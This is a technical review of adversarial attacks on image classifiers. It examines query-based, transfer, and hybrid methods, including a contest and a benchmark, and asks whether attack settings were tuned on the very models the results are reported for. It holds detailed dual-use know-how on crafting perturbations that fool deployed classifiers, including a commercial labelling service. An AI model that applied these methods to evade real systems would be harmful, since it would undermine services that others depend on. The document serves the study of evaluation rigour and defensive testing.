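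With a query limit this tight, it makes sense for the attacker to tune hyperparameters on the surrogates, treating one of the 20 as the target and crafting images on the other 19. This uses computing time instead of queries. Cai and colleagues needed about 18 seconds to craft one image on 20 surrogates with a single graphics card, so 9,800 images would take about two days.

### Can one sweep serve many targets?

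A later attacker can copy the settings without repeating the sweep. If the settings work well on new targets, the published figures of three to five queries per image are a fair estimate of how many that attacker will need.

To test this, a researcher would fix the published settings and attack new images on models that were not used to choose those settings. The test should also include the usual step size of ε/10, to show whether the tuning helps at all on new targets, and settings tuned separately on each new target, to show how much an attacker loses by reusing the published ones. Cai and colleagues took their 20 surrogates and three targets from a library of 56 ImageNet classifiers, which leaves 33 for such a test.

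BASES was also tested on some new targets. On Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, it changed the top label on 91 of 100 images, using a mean of 2.9 queries and a smaller perturbation budget of 12/255. However, this attack was untargeted. Against the ImageNet targets, untargeted attacks with equal weights already succeeded more than 94% of the time on the first query, so good settings can improve such attacks only slightly.

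In a harder, label-only test, they ran BASES against VGG-19 as a stand-in, saved every image it produced, and sent those images in order to each of six other models until the model assigned one to the chosen class. Nearly every attack eventually succeeded on five of the six. On the remaining model, a large vision transformer, success rose from 18% with the first image to 63%. Settings and images developed on VGG-19 can therefore work on other models, but neither experiment compared them with other settings on the new targets. Attacks on robust models may need different surrogates. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) raised BASES's success on the most robust models from 1.26% to 12.55% by using robust surrogates.

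### Surrogates trained on the target's answers

BASES uses surrogates that other people have trained, whereas an older approach trains one to imitate the target. Papernot and colleagues did this in 2017 using only the target's predicted labels. They sent images to the target, trained a surrogate on the labels it returned, and ran an ordinary transfer attack on the surrogate. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) reports that more than 84% of their adversarial examples fooled a network they could reach only through its programming interface.

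The attacker can tune the surrogate's architecture and training with few extra queries. Each training label takes one query, but the attacker can reuse the same labels to train any number of surrogates, holding some out to check which surrogate agrees best with the target. However, agreement on ordinary images only roughly predicts how well adversarial examples will transfer. To find out which surrogate yields the best adversarial examples, the attacker has to test them on the target, which takes one query per image for each surrogate.

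*Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) trains a surrogate for each image attacked. It first queries the target on that image and the 299 images closest to it in a random sample of 10,000. It then trains a small network on the target's outputs and attacks that network. If the result does not fool the target, the method adds it to the training set with the target's output, narrows the search region slightly and trains again. On ImageNet the attack succeeded on all 100 test images, using about 490 queries on average, including the 300 for setup. This average mostly reflects the query limit, because after a success the method uses its remaining queries to look for a closer adversarial example. The changes to the images were large, with an average L∞ distance between 0.12 and 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least about twice the 16/255 that BASES allowed.

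The settings include the narrowing rate and the number of attack steps. Chistyakova and Pautov give fixed values without explaining how they chose them. An attacker tuning on the target could reuse the target's answers to the 300 set-up queries for every setting tried on the same image. Testing five narrowing rates on ten images would then take about 12,400 queries instead of 24,400.

### Searching where a surrogate points

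Other hybrids keep the surrogate fixed and use it to narrow the search. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* (Huang and Zhang, 2019) introduces TREMBA, which uses surrogates to train a generator that turns a short code into a perturbation. The attacker then searches over codes, estimating gradients from the target's scores as in Hayes's experiment. Training the generator requires no queries to the target, but a targeted attack needs a separate generator for each class. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and "tench" (a fish) as the chosen class, the attack averaged 853 queries on VGG-19, compared with 12,283 for a search over pixels.

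The search has a learning rate and a sample size, which is the number of codes tried per gradient estimate. Huang and Zhang say they fine-tuned the learning rate for every attack they compared, but they do not say which models or images they used to do so. They tested five sample sizes on DenseNet-121, one of the target models for which they report results. The untargeted attack averaged 172 queries per image with the sample size they used, 20, and between 150 and 299 with the other four. Testing those four took a total of 928 queries per image, more than five times the reported average. The results do not suggest that they chose the sample size to make TREMBA look better, since a sample size of 10 would have given a lower query count.

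GFCS, introduced in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto, 2022), is simpler. It takes a surrogate's gradient at the current image, tries a step forwards and then backwards along it, and keeps the first step that improves the loss on the target model. If no surrogate's gradient helps, it tries random combinations of a surrogate's class-score gradients. In untargeted attacks with one surrogate, it used a median of 4 to 18 queries, depending on the target model.

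Lord and colleagues tuned only the step length. They chose it on images held out from the final test, but on the same three target models, and their query counts exclude the search. They used one compromise value for all three targets and acknowledge that tuning each separately would do better. Step length can matter a great deal in this kind of attack. When they raised it from 0.2 to 2.0 in SimBA-ODS, an older rival, the median on VGG-16 fell from 117 queries to 15. Much of the apparent progress from P-RGF, another older attack, to ODS-RGF also came from their settings. On ResNet-50, P-RGF needed 62 queries and ODS-RGF needed 33, but P-RGF needed only 16 when they gave it ODS-RGF's default settings.

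An attack can also tune its step size as it runs. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, do this in Prior-OPT, a label-only successor to Sign-OPT that adds surrogate gradients to the random directions it tests. At every iteration it tries several step sizes on the target, and those queries count towards the budget. With enough surrogates, it finds much closer adversarial images. Against the Swin transformer, the average distance from the original image after 10,000 queries was 9.9 for Sign-OPT, 9.6 for Prior-OPT with one surrogate and 2.6 with five.

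The number of directions tested per iteration is still a fixed setting. Ma and colleagues varied it on Swin, one of their reported targets, and found that a small number works better early in the attack and worse later. An attacker who planned to use 10,000 queries per image therefore could not save queries by stopping each trial early, as they could when tuning Hayes's δ, because the value that does best early may not do best by the end. Running five values to the end on ten images would take 500,000 queries.

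## Settings chosen on the reported targets: the momentum attack, a competition and a benchmark

A transfer attacker cannot query the target model to tune an attack. But the researchers who introduced the momentum attack, a standard transfer attack, studied its settings on some of the same models they reported results for.

### Adding up the gradients

In the basic iterative attack, extra steps raise success on the surrogate and often lower it on other models. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, attribute this to overfitting: the attack climbs greedily to a nearby peak in the surrogate's loss, and other models may have no peak there. Their momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, MI-FGSM, follows a running total g of the gradients instead of the latest one. The total starts at zero, and each step makes two updates:

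gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(s(xₜ), y) / ‖∇ₓL(s(xₜ), y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The denominator is the gradient's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Gradients vary in size from step to step, and dividing by this norm puts them on one scale. The step size is α = ε/T, so T steps cannot change any pixel value by more than the budget ε, as *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) notes for the basic attack.

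The momentum attack multiplies its running total of gradients by the decay factor μ at each step, then adds the new gradient. After ten steps, the first gradient has weight μ⁹ and the last has weight 1. With μ = 0 only the latest gradient counts, which is the basic iterative attack. With μ = 1 all ten count equally, and with μ = 2 the first counts 512 times as much as the last. If μ is large enough, the first gradient determines every sign, and ten small steps in the same direction add up to the one-step attack. The useful values of μ therefore lie between those that reproduce two older attacks, neither of which transfers well.

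Dong and colleagues found that successive steps point in more similar directions with momentum than without it. They suggest that this consistency helps the attack escape local maxima specific to the surrogate. Another possible explanation they give is that consistent steps produce a perturbation with a larger Euclidean norm within the same L∞ budget.

### Which models the settings came from

Dong and colleagues aimed to attack a model "without knowing its architecture and parameters, and further, without querying". They used seven ImageNet models and 1,000 images that all seven classify correctly, and limited perturbations to 16/255. They crafted adversarial examples on Inception-v3 at 21 values of μ from 0.0 to 2.0 and plotted the success rates on Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152. Each curve rises to a single peak around 1.0, the value they use throughout. If the sweep used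 all 1,000 images, it required 63,000 predictions from those three models.

All three are also targets in the main results. The other three targets do not appear in the plots. They were trained with ensemble adversarial training, which hardens a network by training it on adversarial examples crafted on itself and on several other networks. The table gives success rates in per cent for examples crafted on Inception-v3.

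| Target | In the plots for μ | One step | Ten steps | Ten steps with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | yes | 28.2 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | yes | 26.2 | 19.9 | 48.0 |
| ResNet-152 | yes | 25.3 | 16.2 | 35.6 |
| Inception-v3, hardened with three models | no | 11.3 | 7.5 | 15.1 |
| Inception-v3, hardened with four models | no | 10.9 | 6.4 | 15.2 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, hardened | no | 4.8 | 4.1 | 7.8 |

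Momentum multiplies the success rate of the ten-step attack by 2.1 to 2.4 on the three plotted models and by 1.9 to 2.4 on the hardened ones. These similar relative gains suggest that μ = 1.0 does not suit only the plotted models. Attacks on Inception-v3 from other surrogates provide another check, because the sweep used Inception-v3 only as the surrogate. Momentum raises success against Inception-v3 from 35.8% to 65.6% with Inception-v4 as the surrogate, and from 26.7% to 53.6% with ResNet-152.

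The sweep therefore violates the stated threat model, but it probably did little to inflate the results. It does not show whether 1.0 is the best value for the hardened models, because there is no curve for them. Testing on the surrogate, Inception-v3, could not have settled the question either, since the attack succeeds there 100% of the time with or without momentum.

Dong and colleagues studied the number of steps in the same way, trying one to ten against the same three targets. As the number of steps increased, success fell gradually for the basic attack but stayed high with momentum. They report results at ten steps, the top of the range. Because α = ε/T, adding steps also makes each step smaller, so the plot varies two settings at once. They used 20 steps in a later experiment on the hardened models, without giving a reason.

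That experiment uses four ordinary models, crafting images on three at a time and testing them on the fourth, the "hold-out" model. The held-out model's results can still guide the choice of method, although it plays no part in crafting the images. The experiment compares three ways of combining the surrogates: averaging their raw class scores, their predicted probabilities or their losses. Averaging raw scores worked best on all four held-out models, for the basic, one-step and momentum attacks. A researcher who had chosen the method on any three of the held-out models would have made the same choice for the fourth, so the leakage cannot have changed the decision.

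Dong and colleagues also compare crafting an adversarial example to training a model, with the surrogates as training data and transfer as generalisation. In this good analogy, the target models are the test set, which researchers normally don't use to choose settings.

### A competition against hidden defences

In 2017, Kurakin and colleagues ran a contest at the NIPS machine-learning conference in which nobody could run such a sweep on the final targets. Teams submitted attacks and defences as programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. Each attack received the images and a perturbation budget, which the organisers drew at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16/255 for each batch of 100 images. It had 500 seconds per batch and received no outputs from the defences while running. Its score was its average success rate over the defences that processed every image.

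The competition had three optional development rounds, with deadlines on August 1, September 1 and September 15, and a final round on October 1. The organisers scored the development rounds on 1,000 images that the teams already had. They scored the final on 5,000 secret images, newly collected so that nobody could have fitted an attack to a familiar dataset.

The organisers scored all submissions after each round, and the contest had a leaderboard on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Kurakin and colleagues do not say exactly what the teams saw. The teams could evidently see running times, because Preferred Networks, the company behind the fourth-placed untargeted attack, recalls that other participants noticed the attack's unusual speed before the contest ended.

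Dong and colleagues' team, TSAIL, entered the momentum attack and won both attack tracks. The untargeted track had 91 attacks. The table gives the average success rate over all the defences and the lowest rate against any one of them, in per cent.

| Untargeted attack | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| TSAIL (momentum) | 78.2 | 13.6 |
| Sangxia | 77.7 | 34.1 |
| Stanford & Sun | 77.4 | 27.2 |
| iwiwi (Preferred Networks) | 76.9 | 13.5 |
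| One-step baseline | 34.6 | 1.7 |

In the targeted track, TSAIL scored 40.2%, ahead of 36.9% for the runner-up and 20.0% for the best baseline. Every targeted attack had at least one defense it never fooled.

This is good evidence for momentum with μ = 1.0, the value both winning entries used. It is weaker evidence that momentum beats its rivals, because the top four untargeted attacks used quite different methods and finished within 1.3 points of one another. Preferred Networks trained a neural network to produce the perturbation directly from the image and its gradients on one hardened model, while nearly all the other teams used repeated gradient steps. The Preferred Networks attack came first when another participant ranked the entries with a method like Google's PageRank, which gave more credit for fooling strong defences.

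An attacker with a single target may also care more about the lowest rate than the average. The runner-up's lowest rate was two and a half times the winner's.

### Hidden but familiar

The defences were secret, but many of their components were publicly known. TSAIL crafted its untargeted examples on eight ImageNet models, including several hardened ones. The second-placed defence used one of these hardened models, Inception-ResNet-v2, as its classifier and added random resizing and padding before it. In the targeted track, TSAIL had seen no transfer in its own tests, so it targeted several commonly used models. This attack won, which suggests that many defences were built on those models.

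TSAIL also won the defence track, and its own defence was presumably among those used to score its attack. The raw scores imply that 105 defences were used, so each could change an attack's average by at most about one point. That maximum is much smaller than the attack's lead over the baseline, but larger than its half-point lead over second place.

Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, used trial and error on the development images to choose the step sizes and which surrogates to include at each step. Huang kept three models out of the ensemble to check transfer. At 16/255, the attack fooled the two hardened models in the ensemble 87.4% and 83.7% of the time, but it fooled two hardened models among the three held out only 62.8% and 58.1% of the time. Judging the attack by its own surrogates would have overestimated its success on similar new models by more than 20 percentage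 points.

### What a returned score gives away

An attacker who can't compute a hidden model's gradients can still sweep over settings if each attempt returns a score. The contest limited this by giving a team at most three development scores for an attack before the final. Picking the best of three variants this way conveys at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Each score was also an average over every defence in the round, so a team could learn little from it about any one of them.

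The final then measured success on new images and against whatever defences the teams had entered by October. Some of these defences may have been unchanged since September, so a team may already have received some information about them. But three averages give far less information than the 21 points on each of Dong and colleagues' curves. If the leaderboard had returned a score every day from July to October, a team could have swept μ four times, and hiding the defences would have done little to prevent tuning.

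Even from three scores, a team would learn which sort of attack works against the current set of defences, which a strict no-query attacker cannot know. The contest is best read as a test of attackers who know roughly what kind of defences to expect but cannot study any particular one.

Its successor relaxed the restriction on queries. The rules in AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* let an attack query the model up to 1,000 times per sample. Attackers could use some of those queries for tuning, but these counted towards the same limit.

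### TA-Bench and its search for a better default

Li and colleagues built TA-Bench to compare more than 30 transfer methods under the same conditions. Its ten main models include convolutional networks, vision transformers and MLP-Mixer. Each serves in turn as the surrogate, with the other nine as targets. Li and colleagues report the targets' accuracy under attack on 5,000 images, averaged over the nine targets and then over the ten surrogates, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The basic iterative attack leaves an average accuracy of 91.58%.

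Most papers had tested each new trick on top of that weak attack. Li and colleagues wanted a stronger base, so they ran a grid search over ways to alter the image before computing each gradient, combined with several kinds of momentum. The winner uses four alterations:

- adding uniform noise to the image
- dropping half of the perturbation's patches at random
- resizing and padding the image at random
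- shifting the image by up to three pixels

It also uses a variant of momentum called PI-FGSM, and this combination leaves 42.42% average accuracy. The next two combinations differ only in the kind of momentum and leave 42.45% and 42.46%. The last of these uses Dong and colleagues' original version. The 0.03-point gap between first and second place is about 135 classifications out of 450,000, so it doesn't matter which of the three came first.

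The choice of alterations matters much more, and the best choice depends on the surrogate. Adding random scaling to the winning combination makes the attack slightly worse overall, with an average remaining accuracy of 43.28%. With EfficientNetV2-M as the surrogate, however, the same addition cuts the remaining accuracy from 52.98% to 44.00%. An attacker who had only that surrogate and used the overall winner would therefore do about nine points worse than with random scaling added.

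Li and colleagues scored every combination on the same ten models and reported the highest score as the result. They left each trick at its default settings because tuning those too would have taken too much computing.

### Fifteen further targets

Li and colleagues held out 15 of TA-Bench's 25 models for a separate test. These are seven convolutional networks and eight vision transformers, many of them larger than the ten main models. For the methods that modify the surrogate or its gradients, Li and colleagues tuned settings such as the choice of network layer on 500 separate images, with the ten main models as validation targets. They then attacked the other 15. The table gives the remaining accuracy in per cent. The last four rows add a further method to the winning combination.

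| Attack | Surrogate | Main models | 15 further models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | average of ten | 91.58 | 93.36 |
| Winning combination | average of ten | 42.42 | 52.65 |
| with ILA++ | average of ten | 41.50 | 52.96 |
| with SE | DeiT-B | 18.61 | 36.42 |
| with LinBP | ConvNeXt-B | 18.81 | 30.81 |
| with MoreBayesian | ResNet-50 | 27.09 | 47.13 |

The winning combination leaves the new models with ten points more accuracy than the main ten. Some of that gap may be selection optimism, but the new models may just be harder to fool. Results for the runner-up combinations on the same 15 models would help to separate these explanations. If the winner had lost its lead there, the search would have overfitted to the main ten. Li and colleagues do not report those results, so the fresh test covers the added methods but not the search.

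The fresh test changed some conclusions about the added methods. ILA++, which works on a middle layer of the surrogate, beat the plain combination by 0.92 points on the main models but lost to it by 0.31 on the new ones. It still helped with seven of the ten surrogates, but with Swin as the surrogate it left the target models with 66.93% accuracy, compared with 48.68% for the plain combination. The layer was one of the settings tuned on the main models, so the tuning may have worked badly for Swin.

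The best single attack also changed. SE, a method designed for vision transformers, led LinBP by 0.20 points on the main models but trailed it by 5.6 on the new ones, where four other attacks also beat SE. Overfitted settings cannot explain this reversal, because SE used the settings from its original paper, while LinBP had a tuned layer. Li and colleagues attribute it to a slight shift in the kind of models attacked. When dozens of attacks are compared, a lead of 0.20 points on nine targets is weak evidence that the same attack will do best on another target.

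MoreBayesian, which fine-tunes the surrogate, was still the best method in its category with the stronger base, and ViT-B, ConvNeXt-B and BEiT-B were still the three best surrogates for the plain combination.

### Knowledge hidden in the test

Information about the target can get into an experiment in ways other than tuning. A deployed classifier usually resizes and crops an image before classifying it, and a transfer attacker doesn't know how. Li and colleagues found that earlier experiments had often skipped this step and fed adversarial images straight into the target. When they restored each target's pre-processing, the targets' average accuracy against the basic attack from ResNet-50 rose from 86.16% to 87.79%, so the attack's success rate fell from 13.84% to 12.21%, or by about an eighth.

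Unequal computation can also make a method look better than it is. A method called VT averages 20 gradients per step, each computed on a noisy copy of the image. Li and colleagues compared it with a plain attack that averaged the same number of gradients over noisy copies, and the plain attack did better. They found the same for two other methods, so averaging probably explains most of the improvement that the methods' inventors had credited to other ideas. Li and colleagues cite a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues for the general point that any image alteration works better when the attack averages over several altered copies. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same number of copies for every method.

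The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues simply gives its untargeted attacks the same step size and number of steps. Matching the computation or the step size makes methods easier to compare, but a researcher could match both and still choose the remaining settings on the reported models instead of on separate validation targets.

### The case for tuning on the reported targets

One argument for choosing settings on the reported targets is that it barely raises the reported figure when the curve is flat, because the best of several near-equal values is little better than the rest. TA-Bench's top three support this for the choice of momentum variant. Dong and colleagues' curve for μ isn't flat over its whole range (0 gives 22.8% on Inception-v4 and 1.0 gives 48.8%), but it peaks at about the same place on all three targets. That agreement is more reassuring than flatness, because a researcher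 who had tuned on any one of the three would have picked much the same value for the other two. However, all three are convolutional networks trained on the same data, so their agreement is weak evidence about a vision transformer. Flatness on average can also mislead, as the nine points lost with EfficientNetV2-M show.

Shared defaults, such as μ = 1.0 and ten steps for every attack, also prevent a common abuse, in which authors favour a new method by tuning it harder than its rivals. But a default can suit one method better than another. In TA-Bench, adding a method called NAA to the basic attack cut the remaining accuracy from 91.58% to 72.65%, the best result of its kind. Adding it to the stronger combination left 42.60%, slightly worse than the combination alone. Both comparisons gave every method the same base, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether NAA is worth using.

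Defaults also carry over leakage from earlier studies. A researcher who copies μ = 1.0 and reports success on Inception-v4 has tuned nothing, but the value comes from a study that used Inception-v4. The leak is small in this case, for the reasons above, but copying the value does not remove it. A default can also stop working well when the conditions change. With default settings and a budget measured by Euclidean length, momentum made almost no difference in TA-Bench, where the basic attack left 92.31% accuracy and the momentum attack 92.34%. Tuning every method on the same separate validation targets would be as fair as using defaults, though it takes more computing.

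The best argument for the practice is that it suits a defender. A company that tests its own classifier holds the weights and can query it without limit, so it can tune an attack on that classifier without assuming access it lacks. The company also wants to know how badly a lucky or well-informed attacker could hurt it, and an untuned attack would understate that.

Even a tuned success rate is not an upper bound. Dong and colleagues' attack fooled Inception-v4 48.8% of the time using one surrogate, with μ at the peak of its curve, and 81.2% of the time using three together. A defender who took the first figure as the worst case would have badly underestimated the attack. In the 2017 contest, average accuracy was also a poor guide to the worst case. TSAIL's winning defence classified 95.3% of adversarial images correctly on average, but only 11.8% of those from the attack that hurt it most.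 The defence with the best worst-case result, 53.6%, ranked 24th.

A defender therefore needs the strongest result over many attacks and surrogates, each tuned on the defender's own model. A published result for an attack tuned on Inception-v4 is no substitute, and it also overstates what an attacker without queries could reliably achieve.

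## Surrogates tuned on a separate set of targets

In *Going Further*, Gubri and colleagues tuned two settings for training the surrogate on validation targets, then reported the transfer attack's success on separate test targets. One setting is the epoch, or pass through the training images, at which training stops. The other is ρ, the neighbourhood size in a training method called sharpness-aware minimization (SAM).

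### When to stop training

A network usually becomes more accurate on clean images until training ends, but it does not keep improving as a surrogate. Gubri and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, dividing the learning rate (which scales each change to the weights) by ten at epochs 50 and 100. They used the surrogate from each epoch to attack ten targets. Success against every target peaked between epochs 51 and 55 and was much lower by the end of training.

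Earlier researchers thought such peaks arose because networks first learn robust features, which small perturbations can't easily disturb, and later learn brittle ones that transfer less reliably. If so, a surrogate trained on robust features alone should get worse with further training, and one trained on brittle features should get better. Gubri and colleagues trained surrogates on two altered versions of CIFAR-10, each containing mostly one kind of feature. Attacks from both kinds of surrogate succeeded most often around the learning-rate cuts and less often afterwards. When the researchers used a single cut and moved it to epoch 75, 100 or 125, the peak moved with it, and with a constant learning rate there was no peak.

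This suggests that an attacker could choose when to stop training the surrogate without using a target model, by stopping a few epochs after a learning-rate cut. The attacker would still have to choose which cut, and the best choice depends on the target. On ImageNet, with 90 epochs and cuts at 30 and 60, the best epoch was 31 or 35 for some targets and 62 or 67 for others. Against two vision transformers, success levelled off without peaking.

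### SAM's two steps

The learning-rate cuts also made the loss less sharp, meaning that it rose less steeply when the weights changed. Gubri and colleagues therefore tried training methods that reduce sharpness directly, mainly SAM. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) had introduced SAM to improve accuracy on ordinary images.

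Write L(w) for the training loss of a network with weights w. Its sharpness is the largest rise in loss within a distance ρ of those weights:

max L(w + e) − L(w), over all e with ‖e‖₂ ≤ ρ.

Finding the exact maximum at every update would take too long, so SAM approximates it. Each update has two steps:

eₜ = ρ · ∇L(wₜ) / ‖∇L(wₜ)‖₂

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · ( ∇L(wₜ + eₜ) + λwₜ )

The first step moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest. If the loss is roughly linear over that distance, this is the point of highest loss within distance ρ. The second step computes the gradient at that point but applies it to the original weights, with learning rate η. The term λwₜ is weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. With ρ = 0, the method reduces to standard training. Each SAM update needs two gradients, so training takes twice as much computation.

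*LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) gives one reason to expect flatness to help. If the target's loss, as a function of the image, looks like a slightly shifted copy of the surrogate's, an adversarial example on a broad peak of the surrogate's loss will still have a high loss on the target, while one on a narrow peak may not. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues found that surrogates with flatter loss around their weights also produced adversarial examples on broader peaks. Flatness can't be the whole explanation, though, because the individual networks that LGV collects had flatter losses than the network it started from, yet were generally worse surrogates.

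Foret and colleagues used ρ = 0.05, and later work on accuracy tried values up to 0.3. Nobody had chosen ρ for transfer, so Gubri and colleagues had to search for a good value.

### Separate targets, images and surrogates

For each candidate ρ, Gubri and colleagues trained three ResNet-50 surrogates on CIFAR-10, crafted adversarial examples from 1,000 training images, and measured success on the validation targets. After choosing ρ, they trained three new surrogates, crafted examples from CIFAR-10's test images, and measured success on the test targets.

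The two groups contain the following architectures. The numbers after a family's name mostly give the depth or width of the network.

| Family | CIFAR-10 validation | CIFAR-10 test | ImageNet validation | ImageNet test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 50, 152 | 18, 50, 101 | 50, 101 | 50, 152 |
| ResNeXt | none | none | 101 | 50 |
| Wide ResNet | 16-8 | 28-10 | 101-2 | 50-2 |
| DenseNet | 121, 169 | 161, 201 | 121 | 201 |
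| VGG | 11, 16 | 13, 19 | 16 | 19 |
| Inception | v1 (GoogLeNet) | v3 | none | v1, v3 |
| Mixer | MLP-Mixer | ConvMixer | none | none |
| Vision transformer | none | none | ViT-B/32, Swin-B | ViT-B/16, Swin-S |

The plots of validation success cover ten CIFAR-10 models, one more than this list. The extra model is probably ResNet-34, which Gubri and colleagues included in the first version of the paper, posted in April 2023.

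Tuning a surrogate on the target itself, rather than on separate targets, can take many queries, and Gubri and colleagues liken it to a query-based attack. To choose when to stop training the surrogate, they tested it after every epoch with 1,000 adversarial examples. The same search on a single real CIFAR-10 target would have taken 150,000 queries.

Early stopping, the main competing method, was also tuned on separate images and validation targets. The selected stopping points were epoch 54 on CIFAR-10 and epoch 66 on ImageNet. If only SAM's ρ had been tuned and the stopping epoch had been chosen arbitrarily, part of SAM's advantage could have come from the extra tuning.

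In the first version, they further avoided favouring their own method by tuning existing attack techniques, such as momentum, on the ordinary surrogate and keeping those settings when switching to the SAM surrogate. The switch still raised the momentum attack's average success rate on ImageNet from 26.8% to 59.6%.

### What the tuned surrogates achieved

The table gives average untargeted success rates (%) over the ten test targets for ResNet-50 surrogates and a perturbation budget of 4/255. Training cost is relative to full standard training, with the ImageNet figure first.

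| Surrogate training | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full standard training | 17.81 | 56.06 | 1; 1 |
| Early stopping | 19.97 | 70.16 | 0.77; 0.36 |
| Averaged weights (SWA) | 20.83 | 60.26 | 1; 1 |
| Slight adversarial training (SAT) | 49.74 | 62.45 | 4; 8 |
| SAM with large ρ | 48.75 | 85.50 | 2; 2 |
| AGSAM with large ρ | 53.14 | 85.72 | 2; 2 |
| LookSAM with large ρ | 34.92 | 77.49 | 1.23; 1.22 |

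SAM with a large ρ beats early stopping by 28.8 percentage points on ImageNet and 15.3 on CIFAR-10. The variant AGSAM rescales the neighbourhood to suit the size of the weights and changes how the two gradients combine. LookSAM saves time by computing SAM's extra gradient only once every five updates.

The comparison with SAT, which trains the surrogate on adversarial examples with very small perturbations, is less fair. Gubri and colleagues used the settings chosen by SAT's inventors instead of tuning them on their own validation targets, and on ImageNet they used the inventors' trained network. SAT's poor results on CIFAR-10 may therefore partly reflect settings that don't suit this test.

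The perturbation budget also affects which method does better. On ImageNet, SAM averages 25.2% across the individual targets and SAT averages 17.9% at a budget of 2/255. They are about level at 4/255, and SAT leads 76.6% to 69.0% at 8/255. SAT does better against the two vision transformers at all three budgets. An attacker choosing between the two methods should therefore run the validation at the budget they intend to use.

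### The validation and test curves

The first version of the paper gives both sets of success rates for each ρ on CIFAR-10, as percentages averaged over nine targets.

| ρ | Validation targets | Test targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 55.59 | 56.61 |
| 0.05 (original SAM) | 78.06 | 79.70 |
| 0.1 | 80.08 | 83.10 |
| 0.2 | 78.62 | 81.11 |
| 0.3 | 81.65 | 85.36 |
| 0.4 | 81.68 | 85.88 |
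| 0.5 | 81.64 | 85.14 |
| 0.6 | 77.36 | 80.38 |
| 0.7 | 76.56 | 80.90 |
| 0.8 | 59.47 | 64.23 |
| 1.0 | 58.63 | 64.39 |

The value ρ = 0.4 scores highest on both the validation targets and the test targets. Tuning on the test targets together, which the rules forbid, would therefore have led to the same choice and the same reported score. On the validation targets, ρ = 0.4 beats ρ = 0.3 by only about three classifications in 9,000, but any choice between 0.3 and 0.5 would have lowered the score on the test targets by less than a point.

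Switching from standard training to SAM with its original ρ of 0.05 raised test success by 23.1 points, and increasing ρ to 0.4 added another 6.2. Only the 6.2 points came from tuning ρ for transfer, so even severe leakage could not have produced most of the improvement.

Success is higher on the test targets than on the validation targets at every ρ. This may be because the validation models, or the images used with them, were harder to attack. In at least the later version, the validation images came from the targets' training data. The difference in success is too large to estimate any selection optimism from these figures.

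The two columns are also not fully independent, because the same surrogates produced both. A training run that happened to yield an unusually good or bad surrogate would change the success rate on both groups of targets. The dip at ρ = 0.2, which appears in both columns, may come from one unlucky run. The later version avoids this problem by taking its main results from new surrogates.

The later plots also showed every SAM variant doing better with a larger ρ than with its original value, on both the validation and the test targets. LookSAM improved very little on the test targets, perhaps because a large neighbourhood requires extra gradients more often than LookSAM computes them.

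### Was ρ 0.3 or 0.4?

The chosen ρ for SAM is 0.3 in the main text of the later version, but 0.4 in its appendix and throughout the first version. The released models might have shown which value was used, and the paper directs readers to a Hugging Face repository for them, *rfn-flatness-transferability*. In early 2025, however, the repository's main branch held only a 25-byte readme and a configuration file.

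The ImageNet success rate for each of the ten targets is the same in both versions, so those results almost certainly come from a surrogate trained with ρ = 0.4. The later CIFAR-10 average comes from newly trained surrogates and includes a tenth target, so it could reflect either value. The best setting won by only a small margin, so perhaps it changed from 0.4 to 0.3 in the larger search, which used three surrogates per setting, and the appendix kept the old value.

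The discrepancy matters for reproducing the surrogates exactly, but it barely affects the conclusions, because the two values differ by 0.52 points on the test targets in the first version.

### How separate the targets were

Each group includes its own independently trained ResNet-50, which is also the surrogate's architecture. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture would match it only by chance, and the attack does best against that target, with SAM reaching 85.7% success on ImageNet. But leaving ResNet-50 out of the average barely changes the gap between SAM and early stopping, which then score 44.6% and 16.3%.

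It is harder to keep similar architectures out of the validation targets than to keep out the test networks themselves. For example, tuning on VGG-11 and VGG-16 and testing on VGG-13 and VGG-19 uses different networks with very similar designs. The DenseNets are just as similar to one another. On CIFAR-10, ConvMixer is the only test target without a close relative among the validation targets. The results therefore apply more to new members of familiar architecture families than to unfamiliar families.

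Gubri and colleagues also trained all the CIFAR-10 targets in the same way, for 150 epochs on the same data, with the same learning rates and weight decay. This could matter, since in another experiment they trained surrogates with seven different amounts of weight decay, and for ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 the best amount was the one they had used for the targets. That amount may simply be a good one, or surrogates may work best when their training resembles the target's. If the second explanation is right, a setting tuned on validation targets that share the same training would not suit a company's model trained differently.

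ImageNet provides a stricter test of ρ. Gubri and colleagues chose ρ on CIFAR-10 and used it on ImageNet without further search. ImageNet has larger images and a hundred times as many classes, and its test targets include vision transformers, which the CIFAR-10 targets did not. SAM still beat early stopping by 28.8 points, even though they chose the early-stopping epoch on ImageNet validation targets.

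That result supports a large ρ, but it doesn't show that 0.4 is the best value on ImageNet. The first version lists 0.4 as the best value on both datasets, but the only other value it reports for ImageNet is the original 0.05. The gain also varied across targets. Compared with early stopping, SAM raised success from 10.8% to 37.9% on Inception-v1, but only from 2.2% to 4.0% on ViT-B/16.

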